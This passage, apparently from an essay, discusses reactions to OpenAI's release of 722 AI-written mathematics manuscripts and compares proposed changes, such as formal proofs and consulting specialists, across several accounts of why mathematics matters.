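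Aaronson's view combines the transmission and understanding accounts. He calls 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history, which would make little sense if only understanding counted. But his answer to questions about practical uses depends on mathematicians understanding the ideas first. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI models to understand and apply the ideas for them.

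### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done"

The harshest reaction came from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) the day after the release. In its statement (*Statements*, 2026), the association rejects the claim that the manuscripts advance mathematics. It calls the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power instead of scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association says it wants science to centre on human understanding, but most of its complaint fits the community account, because it objects that OpenAI ignored the norms by which mathematicians work together and did not ask them.

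AHM points out that AGMAI's recommendations open by asking companies to stop this kind of testing. OpenAI didn't accept that request, and its announcement says it is important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics. Three of the manuscripts Aaronson links to are dated 2 or 5 October, after AGMAI made the request, though the dates may only show when OpenAI finished writing them up. But AHM leaves out AGMAI's other request, to release significant results as soon as possible. Once OpenAI had the results, keeping them secret would also have gone against AGMAI's advice.

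The claim that nobody asked is wrong for at least one result. Cainelli and colleagues, mathematicians who wanted their problems solved, began working with OpenAI in July, and the solution to their Problem 8 is among the 722 manuscripts.

Aaronson notes that many people mocked the sentence on social media. He imagines the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested proofs of all those bizarre identities. Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, had written to Hardy in 1913 with pages of formulas and almost no proofs. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that mathematics has value only if somebody requested it. It also supports AHM a little, because mathematicians spent decades proving what Ramanujan left in his notebooks. Aaronson doesn't defend everything OpenAI does, and he wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, both towards their field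 and on the much larger question of safety.

AHM's point doesn't depend on that sentence. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to mathematics. He objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it treats them as spectators. A company that picks 4,000 problems and publishes whatever it solves has made some of that choice for them, even if every result is correct.

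The release also made work for people. At the eight to ten hours per manuscript that Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported, refereeing all 722 would take three or four people a full year. That isn't much for a whole profession, but the estimate is for papers whose authors can answer questions. And few specialists can read the Unique Games manuscript, so most of the work falls on the people whose problems the model solved.

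### What would have made it a better release

People have proposed several changes, and the accounts differ on some of them. The table shows how each change would probably affect the release. It leaves out the competence account because none of the changes would make the manuscripts much better evidence of a person's competence.

| Change | Transmission | Credit | Understanding | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
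| Attempt fewer problems | Worse | Better | Mixed | Better |
| Solve as many but publish fewer | Worse | Worse | Worse | Mixed |
| Formal proofs for every result | Better | Little effect | Slightly better | Better |
| Consult people working on each problem | Slightly better | Better | Better | Better |
| Clear explanations and full citations | Better | Better | Better | Mostly better |

"Fewer papers" could mean attempting fewer problems or publishing fewer of the solutions. If OpenAI had tried 400 problems instead of 4,000, people would have had more problems left to solve and more time for each result. If it had solved the same 372 but published only 40, other mathematicians might have spent years on the remaining 332 without knowing that a company already had the answers. AGMAI can therefore ask companies to stop testing and also to publish quickly without contradicting itself.

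Cainelli and colleagues suggest something in between for the solutions they received from OpenAI. They don't want to flood arXiv with badly written papers, so they would share the material with researchers in the field who are willing to digest it. Groups would discuss their plans openly, publish what they had understood and present it at conferences, and nobody would build on a result until someone had digested it. The withdrawn papers support this last condition, since one sign error led to the withdrawal of two manuscripts that depended on the same construction. But if researchers have to ask for the material, those with the right contacts will probably see it first. An outsider with a useful idea may never hear about it, which is a drawback on the transmission account and an unfair advantage for insiders on the credit account.

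Formal proofs for every result would have met the transmission account's standard of accuracy, and would probably have stopped OpenAI from posting the three papers it withdrew. They would also help strangers work together, as in the Polymath proposal for the Riemann proof. They would not have addressed Moshkovitz's complaint, because the Unique Games manuscript already included a formal proof.

OpenAI consulted mathematicians, but AGMAI's nine members gave general advice on how to release the results. Consulting the few people who knew each problem best would have been slower but more useful. They could have corrected the citations, said which ideas were new and finished any work of their own that was nearly ready. But OpenAI would have had to share its results with them in confidence, giving them an advantage over everyone else working on the problem.

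Almost everyone would welcome clearer manuscripts, and AGMAI says companies should have their models rewrite each proof with a friendly introduction and precise statements before releasing it. On the community account, the one drawback is that students would have fewer chances to help by simplifying a proof, as Barreto did.
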